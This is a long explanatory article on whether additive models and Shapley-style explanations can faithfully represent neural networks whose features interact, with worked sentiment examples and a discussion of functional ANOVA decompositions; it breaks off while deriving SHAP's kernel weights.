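# Can additive models faithfully represent neural networks whose features interact?

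## Additive models, interactions and what faithfulness means

An additive model predicts by adding up separate contributions, one from each input. A lender's additive model of default risk might have one curve for income, one for age and one for existing debt. To get a prediction, you read a number off each curve and add the numbers. A neural network instead passes its inputs through layers of simple units, each of which mixes many signals, so the effect of a higher income may depend on the applicant's age and debts. That flexibility can make a network more accurate, but it also makes the network much harder to understand.

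Many popular methods still explain a neural network by listing its inputs with a number beside each one. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) point out in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that such a list amounts to a small linear model, in which removing an input with a contribution of 3 should lower the output by 3. US law requires creditors who turn down a loan application to state the principal reasons, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe proposals to generate those reasons with explanation algorithms. If income and debt interact inside the lender's network, one number per input could mislead the applicant about what would have changed the decision, and how badly depends on how closely a sum can approximate the network.

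### From straight lines to curves

The ordinary linear model predicts an outcome y from inputs x₁ to xₚ with the formula

β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

Every input gets a single slope, so an extra year of age has the same effect at 20 as at 70. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, kept the sum and replaced each straight line with a smooth curve whose form comes from the data:

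g(E[y]) = s₀ + s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + … + sₚ(xₚ)

E[y] is the expected outcome for the given inputs, and g is the link function, a fixed transformation that puts the prediction on a scale where adding makes sense. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the usual link is the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)). A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, but log odds can take any value, so any sum corresponds to a valid probability. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.88 and 0.05 have log odds of 0, about 2 and about −3.

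Machine-learning researchers abbreviate the generalised additive model to GAM and call each one-input curve a shape function. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) explains that the effect of one feature in a GAM does not depend on the others, and that the plotted shape functions describe exactly how the model computes its prediction. GAMs are attractive because someone who knows the constant could read values off the plots and redo the calculation by hand.

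### Interactions and how to test for them

In a GAM, the effect of one input cannot depend on the value of another. Statisticians call that dependence an interaction. Enouen and Liu, in *A Detailed Survey of Machine Learning Interpretability through Feature Interactions*, trace the idea to Ronald Fisher's analysis of variance in 1925, which drew on decades of crop records from the Rothamsted research station in England. They credit John Tukey with isolating the key property, non-additivity, in 1949.

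For a function f of two inputs there is a simple test. Pick two values of the first input, a and a′, and two values of the second, b and b′. Then compute

f(a,b) − f(a′,b) − f(a,b′) + f(a′,b′)

This is the effect of moving the first input from a′ to a when the second input is b, minus the effect of the same move when the second input is b′. The result is zero for every choice of values exactly when f is additive. One half of that claim is easy: put a constant plus two one-input functions in place of f, and everything cancels. For the other half, hold a′ and b′ fixed as reference values, set the expression to zero and rearrange:

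f(a,b) = f(a,b′) + f(a′,b) − f(a′,b′)

The right-hand side is a function of a alone plus a function of b alone, minus a constant, so it is an additive model. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) works through the case in which each input has only two possible values, as when a word is either present or hidden. With two such inputs, a single calculation shows whether they interact.

With more than two inputs, you have to repeat the test at every setting of the remaining ones. For example, if the function is the product of three inputs, each equal to 1 or −1, testing the first two gives 4 when the third is 1 and −4 when it is −1. Averaging over the third input would give zero and miss the interaction.

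*Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) gives a general definition, under which a set of inputs interacts if f cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out at least one input in the set. A three-way interaction therefore requires all three pairs to interact as well, as they do in the product.

The order of a term is the number of inputs it uses. A GAM has terms of order one, and a GA2M adds selected terms of order two, each of which a reader can still inspect as a heat map. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) defines a GAM of order n, with terms of up to n inputs each, and notes that every function qualifies once n reaches the total number of inputs. A sum with interactions can therefore describe any network if its order is unlimited, so the useful question is how low the order can be while the description stays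 accurate.

A function with an interaction term can also be split into separate and joint terms in more than one way. Park, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, give the example x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, which can also be written as −x₁ + x₂ + x₁(x₂ + 2). The separate term for x₁ slopes upward in the first version and downward in the second, so a reader who saw only the separate curves would draw opposite conclusions from the two. The functional ANOVA removes the ambiguity by fixing one split relative to a stated distribution of inputs. The four-point test avoids the problem because it uses only the function's outputs. When each input takes the values 0 and 1, the test gives 1 for either version.

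### The answer depends on the scale

Suppose two approving words in a film review each add 2 to the log odds that the review is positive, starting from 0. With neither word, one, the other, or both, the log odds are 0, 2, 2 and 4. The test gives zero, so the model is additive in log odds. The same model's probabilities are 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98, for which the test gives about −0.28. The first approving word raises the probability by 38 percentage points and the second by only 10, because the probability is already close to 1.

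Medical statisticians routinely deal with interactions that depend on the scale of measurement. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* defines the interaction between two treatments as p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀, which is the four-point test on response rates. It also gives an odds-ratio version, whose logarithm is the same test on log odds. A trial can show an interaction in response rates and none in log odds, or the reverse. The scale can also change which inputs look important. In a machine-learning example in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), the leading features came in a different order when the model was explained in log odds rather than probabilities.

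Some interactions are not artefacts of the scale. Šimkovic and Träuble (2021), in *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, summarise a result from measurement theory: whether rescaling can remove an interaction depends on whether the lines in a plot of it cross. An increasing transformation can stretch or squeeze the gaps between outputs, but it cannot change which of two outputs is larger. So if an input raises the output in one context and lowers it in another, no increasing transformation will make the function additive. Interactions in which each input always moves the output in the same direction, and only the size of the effect varies, may be artefacts. With two inputs of two values each, some rescaling will remove them.

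For classifiers, researchers usually test additivity on log odds. A claim that a network "is additive" without a stated scale is incomplete.

### A worked example: "not good"

When a network is not additive, it is still possible to fit an additive model to its outputs and see how well it does. A simpler model fitted in this way is a surrogate. The fit needs a score, and a common one is the reconstruction R², which for a network f and a surrogate g is

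R² = 1 − (average of (f − g)²) / (variance of f)

An R² of 1 means the surrogate reproduces the network's outputs exactly on the chosen inputs. An R² of 0 means it does only as well as always predicting the network's average output, and a worse surrogate scores below zero.

A sentiment model whose score is the log odds that a text is positive might give −3 for "not good", 2 for "good" alone, −1 for "not" alone and 0 with both words hidden. The test gives −3 − (−1) − 2 + 0 = −4, so the model is not additive. No rescaling of the score would make it additive, because "good" raises the score on its own and lowers it after "not".

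If the four cases have equal weight, the additive model with the smallest squared error gives each word an effect equal to the average score with the word minus the average score without it. For "not", this is −2 − 1 = −3. For "good", the average is (2 − 3)/2 = −0.5 with the word and (0 − 1)/2 = −0.5 without it, so its fitted effect is zero.

| Visible words | Model's score | Best additive fit | Score minus fit |
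|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| "good" | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| "not" | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| "not good" | −3 | −2 | −1 |

The scores have a variance of 3.25 and the squared errors average 1, so R² is 2.25/3.25, or about 0.69. Many people would accept a surrogate with that R², even though this one gives "good" no role in a model where showing or hiding "good" always moves the output by 2. The two movements have opposite signs, so they cancel in the average. No other additive model fits these four cases better.

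### What "faithful" can mean

Researchers do not agree on what makes an explanation faithful. Shanklin and colleagues use the word for how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour on a particular input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses it for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's underlying reasoning process, and separates that from plausibility, since a fluent and convincing explanation can still misdescribe the computation. For additive models, it helps to split faithfulness into three questions.

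One question is whether any additive model can equal the network exactly. A single non-zero result on the four-point test is enough to show that none can, and this is true of the "not good" model. Knowing that no exact match exists doesn't tell us whether the discrepancy is large or too small to matter.

Another is how closely an additive model matches the network on a stated set of inputs. From here on, "faithfulness" means this closeness, which some papers call fidelity. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes the standard procedure as comparing the surrogate's outputs with the original model's, either generally or near one input. The choice of inputs can determine the result. On just the two cases in the example without "not", an additive model that gives "good" an effect of 2 has an R² of 1.

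Real data show the same sensitivity. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80 per cent of the income range, and fitted a linear surrogate to its outputs. The surrogate's R² was about 0.65 within that range and 0.29 on the lowest-income tenth. Eshbaugh reads the drop as a sign that the network is highly nonlinear there. That is plausible, but R² also falls when the outputs vary less, so a low value on a narrow slice of the data doesn't always mean large errors.

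A poor linear fit is also weak evidence that an additive model would fit poorly, because linearity is a stricter requirement than additivity. In another of Eshbaugh's experiments, a network learned the function x·sin(x) from a single input, and the linear surrogate's R² was −0.01. But any function of one input is additive by definition, because its only shape function is the function itself.

Different scores can also disagree. Shanklin and colleagues compare three. Infidelity, the closest to the R² above, is the mean squared error of an explanation's predictions of how the output changes when the input changes. The other two apply to a selected set of words. Sufficiency measures how much the probability of the predicted class drops when only those words are kept, and comprehensiveness measures how much it drops when they are removed.

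On "not good", the model predicts the negative class with a probability of 0.95. That probability falls to 0.73 if only "not" is kept and to 0.12 if only "good" is kept, so "not" scores better on both measures as the one-word explanation. The measures must agree here because, with two words, keeping one is the same as deleting the other. They can disagree in other cases, and Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that requiring faithfulness alone leaves choices open, and that whoever picks a score has to justify those choices for the intended use.

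The network's outputs cannot show whether the terms of the additive model describe how the network computes. For example, two different programs could compute the same score from "good" and "not", where each word is 1 when present and 0 when hidden. One could compute 2·good − not − 4·good·not. The other could start with 2·good, flip its sign if "not" is present, and then subtract 1 for "not". The programs give identical scores in all four cases, but only the second contains anything like a step for negation.

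A network's output can also be additive even though the network multiplies features internally. For example, it could compute eᵃ and eᵇ, multiply them and take the logarithm, which gives a + b. Enouen and Liu describe a related distinction between traditional interpretability, which looks for the inputs that contributed to a prediction, and mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the structures inside the network that control it.

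These questions are separate from whether the surrogate predicts real outcomes well. In Eshbaugh's test on medical insurance costs, a linear surrogate reproduced the network's outputs with an R² of 0.92, but its R² against the actual costs was only 0.67, below the 0.78 of a linear model trained directly on the data. So a GAM fitted to a network's outputs and a GAM trained on the same data as the network are different models, and a good result for one doesn't carry over to the other.

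### The parts of a transformer

Much of the evidence concerns transformers, the type of network used in today's large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. Its layers then update the vector at each position.

Attention is the step that moves information between positions. In Leemann and colleagues' description, each attention head (a layer usually has several) computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The head compares one token's query with the keys of the others to get a score for each. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1 by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The head's output is the weighted average of the value vectors.

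Attention takes a weighted average of tokens, so each token's contribution depends on which others are present. If two tokens have equal scores, each gets a weight of one half. Adding a third token with the same score reduces each weight to a third, whatever the new token means. Leemann and colleagues use this dependence to prove that a simplified transformer cannot represent additive functions of its tokens, apart from trivial ones.

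A transformer also contains multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which are small networks that process each position separately. In most designs, attention heads and MLP layers add their outputs to the vector at each position, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. An output layer then converts the total into one score per class or per possible next token. With two classes, the difference between the two scores is the log odds.

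So the final vector is a sum of contributions from the token's starting vector and from every head and MLP layer. This doesn't make a transformer additive in its components, because each component computes its contribution from the total that earlier components have built up. Removing one component may therefore change what later ones contribute.

Masking and ablation are two common ways to intervene on a network. Masking hides chosen inputs, either by deleting tokens or by replacing them with a placeholder. Deletion shortens the text and leaves fewer tokens to average over, while a placeholder keeps the length but has its own value vector, so the "score with both words hidden" in the example above would depend on which method the experimenter chose. Either method may also create text unlike anything in the training data, on which the network may behave oddly. In ablation, the experimenter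 sets a component's output to zero, or to a fixed value such as its average over many texts, and measures the change in the network's output.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A theorem can show whether additive models can exactly equal a whole class of networks, but it applies to real networks only if they meet its assumptions. It usually doesn't show how far a model's output is from the network's on ordinary inputs. Experiments with a known answer can help estimate this gap. Researchers write down a function, train a network on it or apply an explanation method to it, and compare the result with the known answer. These functions are artificial, though, and nobody knows how closely they resemble what a network learns from real data.

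Comparing an additive model with an unrestricted one trained on the same data shows how much interactions improve accuracy on that task. This is only indirect evidence about a particular network, which may have learned interactions that the task did not require. Measuring the trained network itself is more direct. For tabular data or images, researchers can compute the R² of an additive surrogate, and for text they can mask tokens and check whether the effects are additive. Both methods measure how close the network is to additive on the chosen inputs and scale.

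Only interventions on the components test how the network computes, since everything else on the list relies on outputs. They are also the hardest to interpret. If an ablation changes nothing, the component may have been idle, or a later one may have compensated for its removal.

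## The functional ANOVA: what holds for any function

The functional ANOVA gives one split of a function into terms for individual inputs and terms for their interactions, by averaging the function over a stated distribution of inputs, such as a dataset or a rule for hiding words at random. It uses only a network's outputs and applies to practically every network, so having such a decomposition is not evidence that a network is simple.

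### Hoeffding's formula

Suppose the d inputs X₁ to X_d are independent, so that the value of one carries no information about the others. For a set T of inputs, write E[f | X_T] for the network's average output when you hold the inputs in T at given values and let the rest vary. The term for a set S is then

f_S = Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) E[f | X_T]

Here |S| is the number of inputs in S, and T runs over every subset of S, including S itself and the empty set. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, credit the formula to Wassily Hoeffding's work of 1948. With two inputs it gives four terms:

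f₀ = E[f]

f₁ = E[f | X₁] − E[f]

f₂ = E[f | X₂] − E[f]

f₁₂ = f − E[f | X₁] − E[f | X₂] + E[f]

A main effect is how much the average output changes when you fix one input. The interaction f₁₂(a, b) is the average result of the four-point test from the previous section, run at the point (a, b) with the reference values a′ and b′ drawn at random.

Adding the four lines gives back f because the other terms cancel. The alternating signs produce the same cancellation for any number of inputs, so the full sum is always exact. The function f only has to be square-integrable, meaning that the average of f² is finite, which is true of any network with bounded outputs.

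Each term other than the constant also averages to zero over any one of its own inputs. Take two different terms. At least one of them has an input that the other lacks, and averaging their product over that input gives zero. Statisticians say that the terms are orthogonal. There are therefore no covariances between terms, and the variance of the network's output is a plain sum:

Var(f) = sum of Var(f_S) over all non-empty sets S

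### How much variance the omitted terms carry

The exact sum has 2^d terms for d inputs, so it soon becomes too long to read and therefore of little use. A house-price model with eight inputs has 256 terms: a constant, 8 main effects, 28 pairs and 219 terms of order three or more. With 20 inputs, the sum has over a million terms, of which only 210 are main effects or pairs. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, note that neural versions of the model usually stop at order one or two because the number of component networks grows exponentially. *L2 Boosting on generalized Hoeffding decomposition for dependent variables* (2013) warns that even order two may give too many terms. For example, an image of 28 by 28 pixels has 306,936 pairs of pixels.

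So a readable description has to drop terms, and its accuracy depends on how much of the variance those terms account for. When the inputs are independent, the constant and the main effects form the additive model with the smallest mean squared error, and its reconstruction R² is the main effects' share of Var(f). Adding every pairwise term gives the best model of order two, and the same pattern holds for higher orders.

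An additive model can't reproduce any part of the interactions because they are orthogonal to every function of a single input. *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (2023) gives a short proof of the converse, that the best fit to f always leaves an orthogonal remainder r. Suppose instead that r has a positive average product b with some function h that the fit was allowed to use. Adding λh to the fit changes the mean squared error by λ²E[h²] − 2λb. This is negative for a small enough positive λ, so the fit wasn't the best one.

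No theorem can guarantee that the omitted share is small for every function. For example, if f is the product of 20 fair coin flips, each scored 1 or −1, the term of order 20 accounts for all the variance, so the best model of order 19 has an R² of zero. A large enough network can compute this product.

There are better guarantees for restricted classes of functions. The effective dimension, in the superposition sense, is the order at which a truncated sum becomes accurate enough. *Effective dimension of some weighted pre-Sobolev spaces with dominating mixed partial derivatives* (2017) bounds it for certain classes of smooth functions. As the tolerated error ε shrinks, the bound grows only in proportion to log(1/ε)/log(log(1/ε)), which is very slow. But the bound applies to a trained network only if it belongs to one of those classes. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero below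 a threshold and rise linearly above it. The resulting kinks usually rule out the mixed derivatives that such classes require.

### Words that are visible or hidden

The decomposition is easiest to compute when every input has two values, as when an experimenter shows or hides each word of a text. For each word, let u be 1 if the word is hidden and −1 if it is visible. Any function of d such words is a sum of products of these signs, with one coefficient c_A for each set A of words:

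f = Σ over A of c_A × (product of u over the words in A)

This is the Boolean Fourier transform. To get c_A, you multiply the function by the corresponding product of signs and average over all 2^d cases. If you hide each word independently with probability one half, each product averages to zero over any one of its words, so the Fourier terms are the functional ANOVA terms. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, ICML 2026) points out that this equivalence depends on the probability of one half and that real data rarely meet this condition.

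The sentiment model from the previous section scored 0 with both words hidden, 2 for "good", −1 for "not" and −3 for "not good". Averaging those four scores with the right signs gives

score = −0.5 + 0·u_good + 1.5·u_not − 1·u_good·u_not

The last coefficient is the four-point test's result, −4, divided by 4, or −1. The squares of the three non-constant coefficients are 0, 2.25 and 1, which add up to 3.25, the variance of the scores. The additive part therefore has an R² of 2.25/3.25, or 0.69, as before.

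### The same model with fewer words hidden

If we keep each word with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, only the weights on the four cases change. The model, its four scores and the result of the four-point test stay the same.

| Visible words | Probability | Model's score | Best additive fit | Score minus fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" | 0.81 | −3 | −2.96 | −0.04 |
| "good" | 0.09 | 2 | 1.64 | 0.36 |
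| "not" | 0.09 | −1 | −1.36 | 0.36 |
| neither | 0.01 | 0 | 3.24 | −3.24 |

The additive R² rises from 0.69 to about 0.94 when the probability p of keeping a word rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If each word is coded as 1 when visible and 0 when hidden, the interaction term is −4(good − p)(not − p), and its variance is 16p²(1 − p)². This variance is 1 out of a total of 3.25 at p = 0.5, and about 0.13 out of 2.26 at p = 0.9.

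The fit is worst on the empty text, where it is off by more than 3 points, but that input now has a weight of only 1 per cent. So a fit can have an R² of 0.94 and still be badly wrong on a rare input.

The main effects have also changed. The average effect of showing "good" is 2 − 4p, because the word adds 2 when "not" is hidden and subtracts 2 when "not" is visible. The effect is zero at p = 0.5. At p = 0.9 it is −1.6, so a chart of main effects would list "good" as a negative word. That average is correct for texts that usually contain "not", but a reader could easily mistake it for a fixed property of the word.

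The exclusive-or function (XOR), a purer interaction, shows the same effect more strongly. It is 1 when exactly one of two words is visible and 0 otherwise. Its additive R² is zero when each word is visible half the time and about 0.78 when each is visible nine times in ten.

A text may not look additive even under light masking, because the number of words hidden together matters as much as the chance of hiding each one. For example, a text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs of words, and hiding each word with probability 0.1 removes ten words on average. Those hidden words can still interact.

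The expansion is unique once the inputs have a unique distribution (Borgonovo, Morris and Plischke, 2018, *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions*), but often several distributions are defensible. Borgonovo, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis with Mixtures*, find that if the analyst reports results under each distribution, there is no longer a single answer, and if the analyst mixes the distributions, the inputs are no longer independent. The two masking rules above illustrate the second problem. If half the texts follow the 0.5 rule and half the 0.9 rule, seeing "good" makes it more likely that the text came from the 0.9 half, and hence that "not" is visible too. Because the inputs are dependent, Hoeffding's formula no longer applies in the form given above.

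### Moving terms between main effects and interactions

Even with a fixed distribution, the terms in a fitted model's formula may differ from the functional ANOVA terms. The formula 2·good − not − 4·good·not from the previous section gives "good" a separate effect of 2, but the functional ANOVA gave it an effect of zero under one masking scheme and −1.6 under the other.

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, use logical functions to show how confusing this can get. If two yes-no inputs are independent and equally likely to be yes or no, AND and OR both split into a constant, the same two main effects and a multiple of XOR. They differ only in the constant and the sign of the XOR term, although most people would think of them as different kinds of interaction. Main effects make up most of what people call an AND interaction.

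Their remedy, called purification, moves everything that a main effect can express out of the interactions. It works on models whose terms are tables, such as sums of small decision trees. The two-word example, with all four cases weighted equally, illustrates the steps.

1. Start with the pair table from 2·good − not − 4·good·not. It holds −4 where both words are visible and 0 elsewhere.
2. The row for visible "good" averages −2. Subtract that average from both cells of the row and add it to the separate effect of visible "good", which falls from 2 to 0. The row for hidden "good" already averages zero.
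3. The column for visible "not" now averages −1 and the column for hidden "not" averages 1. Move both averages into the separate effect of "not", which becomes −2 when the word is visible and 1 when it is hidden.
4. The two values for "not" average −0.5. Move that into the constant.

The pair table now contains only 1 and −1, every row and column averages to zero, and the result matches the Fourier coefficients. No step changed any prediction, because each amount subtracted from one term was added to another. For larger models, the algorithm starts with the highest-order interactions and works down.

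If the inputs are correlated, fixing the columns can disturb the rows, so the algorithm must repeat the steps. Lengerich and colleagues prove that it converges quickly, with the bound on the amount left to move halving on each pass. In their simulations, nearly everything moved in the first pass.

The effect on real models can be large. Lengerich and colleagues fitted boosted trees with pairwise interactions to California house prices, and the unpurified term for latitude and longitude implied that the most expensive real estate was in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this artifact and revealed the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco. They also trained models to imitate COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Many main effects in the unpurified boosted trees had the opposite sign from those in GAMs trained on the same data, which matters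 because the sign of an effect is about the most important thing to get right when auditing a risk score for bias. Purification brought the two sets of effects much closer together.

Purification still needs a distribution to set the weights in its averages. Lengerich and colleagues compared uniform weights, weights from the training data and a blend of the two, and the choice sometimes changed the curves dramatically. They consider the true data distribution correct. That seems right for describing a model's behaviour in ordinary use, but it doesn't help with experiments that hide words, where the experimenter invents the distribution.

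Additive models made of neural networks have the same problem. In *Neural Decomposition*, Märtens and Yau (2020) observe that a network for a pair of inputs can represent any main effect of one input if its weights on the other are zero. Without constraints, the pair networks can absorb variation that belongs to the main effects. Märtens and Yau train the networks under the constraint that each term integrates to zero over each of its inputs, and *pureGAM* (2022) also imposes purity during training. Purifying an ordinary network, one not built as a sum, first requires approximating it with tables, which adds further error.

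### Dependent inputs

Income and debt are correlated in most loan data, and neighbouring words are far from independent. When inputs are dependent, Hoeffding's formula goes wrong even in trivial cases. Suppose the network's output is just x₂, both inputs have mean zero, and the average value of x₂ for a given x₁ is ρx₁. The formula gives x₁ a main effect of ρx₁, although the output doesn't depend on x₁, and adds an "interaction" of −ρx₁ to cancel it. The terms still sum exactly to the output, but an additive function now has an interaction term, and that term depends only on x₁.

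Giles Hooker proposed a better definition in 2007. Ferrere and colleagues state it as an optimisation problem: among all collections of functions g_S, one for each set of inputs, find the one that minimises

E[(Σ over S of g_S(X_S) − f(X))²]

subject to the condition that each term is orthogonal to every function of a strict subset of its inputs. In symbols, E[f_S(X_S)·g(X_T)] = 0 whenever T is a strict subset of S. One of the functions may use all the inputs, so it is always possible to bring the error down to zero. The orthogonality condition is what picks out one exact split from the many available. Researchers call it hierarchical orthogonality, and for tables it amounts to the purification rule that every weighted row and column average must be zero. In the example of the last paragraph, Hooker's definition gives x₂ as the main effect of the second input and nothing else.

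When inputs are dependent, the terms satisfy a weaker form of orthogonality. *A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures* (2014) explains that two terms are guaranteed to be orthogonal only if the inputs of one include all the inputs of the other, and that the terms solve a set of coupled equations instead of having separate formulas. Two main effects may be correlated, so the terms' variances no longer necessarily add up to the total variance. For example, if f = x₁ + x₂ and each input has a variance of 1, a correlation of 0.5 gives a total variance of 3. Each main effect contributes 1, and their covariance contributes the remaining 1. With a correlation of −0.5, the total is only 1, so each main effect has as much variance as the whole function. *Generalized ANOVA Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (Chastaing et al., 2011) likewise warns that the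 classical variance shares are hard to interpret when inputs depend on each other.

With three or more dependent inputs, Hooker's main effects may not be the best additive surrogate. Suppose a network multiplies two independent fair signs, x₁ and x₂, each 1 or −1, and ignores a third input, x₃, that equals their product 95 per cent of the time. Hooker's decomposition correctly consists of one interaction between x₁ and x₂, with no main effects. Yet the additive surrogate 0.9x₃, which uses only the input the network ignores, has an R² of 0.81 on this distribution. When inputs are dependent, an additive surrogate can therefore have a high R² because one input predicts an interaction between others.

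### Explicit solutions for categorical and continuous inputs

Hooker's definition does not specify how to compute the terms. Chastaing and colleagues, among others, proved that a unique solution exists under conditions on the distribution, but they did not give explicit building blocks for it. Ferrere and colleagues supplied these in 2026, first for categorical inputs and then for continuous ones.

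For categorical inputs they use functions of the form

φ_A(x) = (product of signs for the inputs in A) / p_A(x_A)

The sign for an input is 1 if it has a chosen value, −1 if it has the last value on its list, and 0 otherwise. The denominator p_A is the probability of the observed values of the inputs in A. Averaging φ_A times a function of fewer inputs weights each case by its probability, and dividing by p_A removes that weight. This leaves an unweighted sum in which the 1 and the −1 of some input cancel. Ferrere and colleagues show that if every combination of values has positive probability, every function of the inputs can be written as a weighted sum of these functions in exactly one way. Finding the coefficients means solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per combination, which they say is feasible with ordinary computing resources for up to about 10,000 combinations.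 For fair yes-no inputs, the functions reduce, apart from a constant factor, to the products of signs in the Boolean Fourier transform.

The continuous version replaces the signs with Legendre polynomials, a standard family whose members, apart from the constant one, integrate to zero between −1 and 1. Each building block is a product of such polynomials divided by the joint density of the inputs involved, and the same cancellation makes it orthogonal to every function of fewer of those inputs. Ferrere and colleagues prove that the blocks form a Riesz basis. This means that every square-integrable function has exactly one expansion in them, and that two constants, C_min and C_max, control its stability:

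C_min × (sum of squared coefficients) ≤ E[f²] ≤ C_max × (sum of squared coefficients)

The lower bound prevents large coefficients from cancelling to give a small function, so small changes in the network can't cause large changes in the terms.

The theorem assumes that the inputs fill a box and that their density lies between two positive constants throughout it, so every combination of values in the box must be possible. The assumption fails in a loan dataset with age and years of employment, because nobody aged 20 has worked for 30 years. It is also close to failing when two inputs are nearly copies of each other, and a large upward curve for one can then almost cancel a large downward curve for the other.

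### Combinations that never occur

Suppose the empty text never occurs in the "not good" example. The additive formula 4 − 2·good − 5·not then matches the three remaining scores exactly: 2 for "good", −1 for "not" and −3 for both. Its R² is 1, however often each of the three texts appears. For the empty text, though, the formula gives 4 where the model gives 0. If the model had also given 4, it would have been additive everywhere. The four-point test needs all four scores, so the other three aren't enough to tell whether "not" and "good" interact in the model.

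Ferrere and colleagues use a similar three-case example, which contradicts part of their claim that their categorical decomposition works for any pattern of missing combinations. The pair function takes the values 1/(1 − q₁ − q₂), −1/q₂ and −1/q₁ on three cases with probabilities 1 − q₁ − q₂, q₂ and q₁. Its average is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, but hierarchical orthogonality requires an average of zero. The proof needs a complete grid of values for the signs to cancel, and the missing case removes part of the grid. The theorem is sound when all combinations can occur, a condition called full support. Ferrere and colleagues acknowledge that uniqueness requires it.

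Real datasets usually lack some combinations of feature values. One of their examples, a mushroom dataset with 22 categorical features, has about 10¹⁴ possible combinations but only 8,124 observed samples. An analyst can proceed in two main ways, each with a drawback.

One option is to keep to the observed cases and accept that several decompositions describe the network equally well. Ferrere and colleagues choose among them with a greedy algorithm that goes through the building blocks from the lowest order upwards, keeping a block only if the earlier ones can't reproduce it. This favours main effects over interactions, which gives a simpler description but makes some attributions arbitrary. If two inputs are always equal, the algorithm attributes their effect to whichever comes first in its list, even if the network uses only the other. Ferrere and colleagues justify using the observed distribution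 by pointing out that the model was trained on no other. That is reasonable for summarising past behaviour, but a deployed network also returns scores for applicants unlike anyone in the training data, and the summary may be badly wrong for them.

The other way is to treat the inputs as if they were independent. Park and colleagues do this by averaging over the separate distribution of each input, which makes the decomposition unique for any function. But the artificial distribution includes combinations that never occur. Pairing each latitude in the California data with each longitude puts some districts in the ocean. Two networks that agree on every real district can differ at those points, because neither was trained on them, and they would then get different main effects for the real districts as well.

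### What remains open for a particular network

None of these theorems determines how a given network's variance divides between low-order and high-order terms. They hold for both the product of 20 signs, which has an additive R² of zero, and a linear model, which has an additive R² of one. Ferrere and colleagues report that main effects and pairwise interactions reproduced most of the variance in the networks and tree models they tested, but this is an empirical finding about those models and datasets.

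For independent inputs, we can estimate how the variance divides by running the network on random pairs of inputs. If the two inputs in each pair share the value of X_i and are otherwise independent, the covariance of their outputs, estimated over many pairs, equals the variance of the main effect of X_i. In the two-word example with equal weights, this covariance is 2.25 when the pairs share "not" and 0 when they share "good". Summing the covariances over all i and dividing by the total variance gives the additive R² without computing the 2^d terms. A sample can show that the omitted share is probably small, but it can't show that the share is exactly zero.

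With dependent inputs, the estimates have less theoretical support. Ferrere and colleagues must estimate the density before building their functions, and they say the main limitation of their work on continuous inputs is that this procedure lacks a statistical analysis. Their theorem guarantees that a unique set of terms exists, but it doesn't show how much data it takes to find them.

The two programs for "not good" in the previous section also have the same four coefficients, so the decomposition can't show which of them a network runs.

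## Theorems on Shapley values and other additive explanations

A functional ANOVA with thousands of terms is too long to be useful to a loan applicant. LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation methods, give each input a single number for one particular prediction. These numbers, together with a constant, define an additive surrogate. When you explain one text, each word is either visible or hidden, so its shape function has only two values, and the word's number is the difference between them. To predict the network's score on a partly hidden text, you add the numbers of the visible words to the constant.

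### How LIME and SHAP get their numbers

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, hides random parts of the input, runs the network on each altered copy and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. In the "not good" example, the network outputs 0 with both words hidden, 2 for "good", −1 for "not" and −3 for "not good". If each hidden word halves a copy's weight, the fit gives "good" −0.67 and "not" −3.67. Equal weights give 0 and −3, as before. If the weight falls off very steeply, the numbers approach −2 and −5, which are the effects of showing each word when the other is visible. LIME's results therefore depend on how the analyst chooses to weight the copies.

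SHAP uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the payout of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the words, and the payout is the change in score between the text with every word hidden and the full text. A word's Shapley value is the change in score when that word is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the words one at a time.

| Order of adding | Effect of "good" | Effect of "not" |
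|---|---|---|
| "good", then "not" | 2 − 0 = 2 | −3 − 2 = −5 |
| "not", then "good" | −3 − (−1) = −2 | −1 − 0 = −1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0 | −3 |

The values add up to −3, the change in score. But "good" gets zero, as it did in the least-squares fit, and the pair (0, −3) doesn't show that the words interact.

Lundberg and Lee, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), prove that a regression like LIME's produces the Shapley values if a copy with k of the d inputs visible has the weight

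(d − 1) / [C(d,k) × k × (d − k)]

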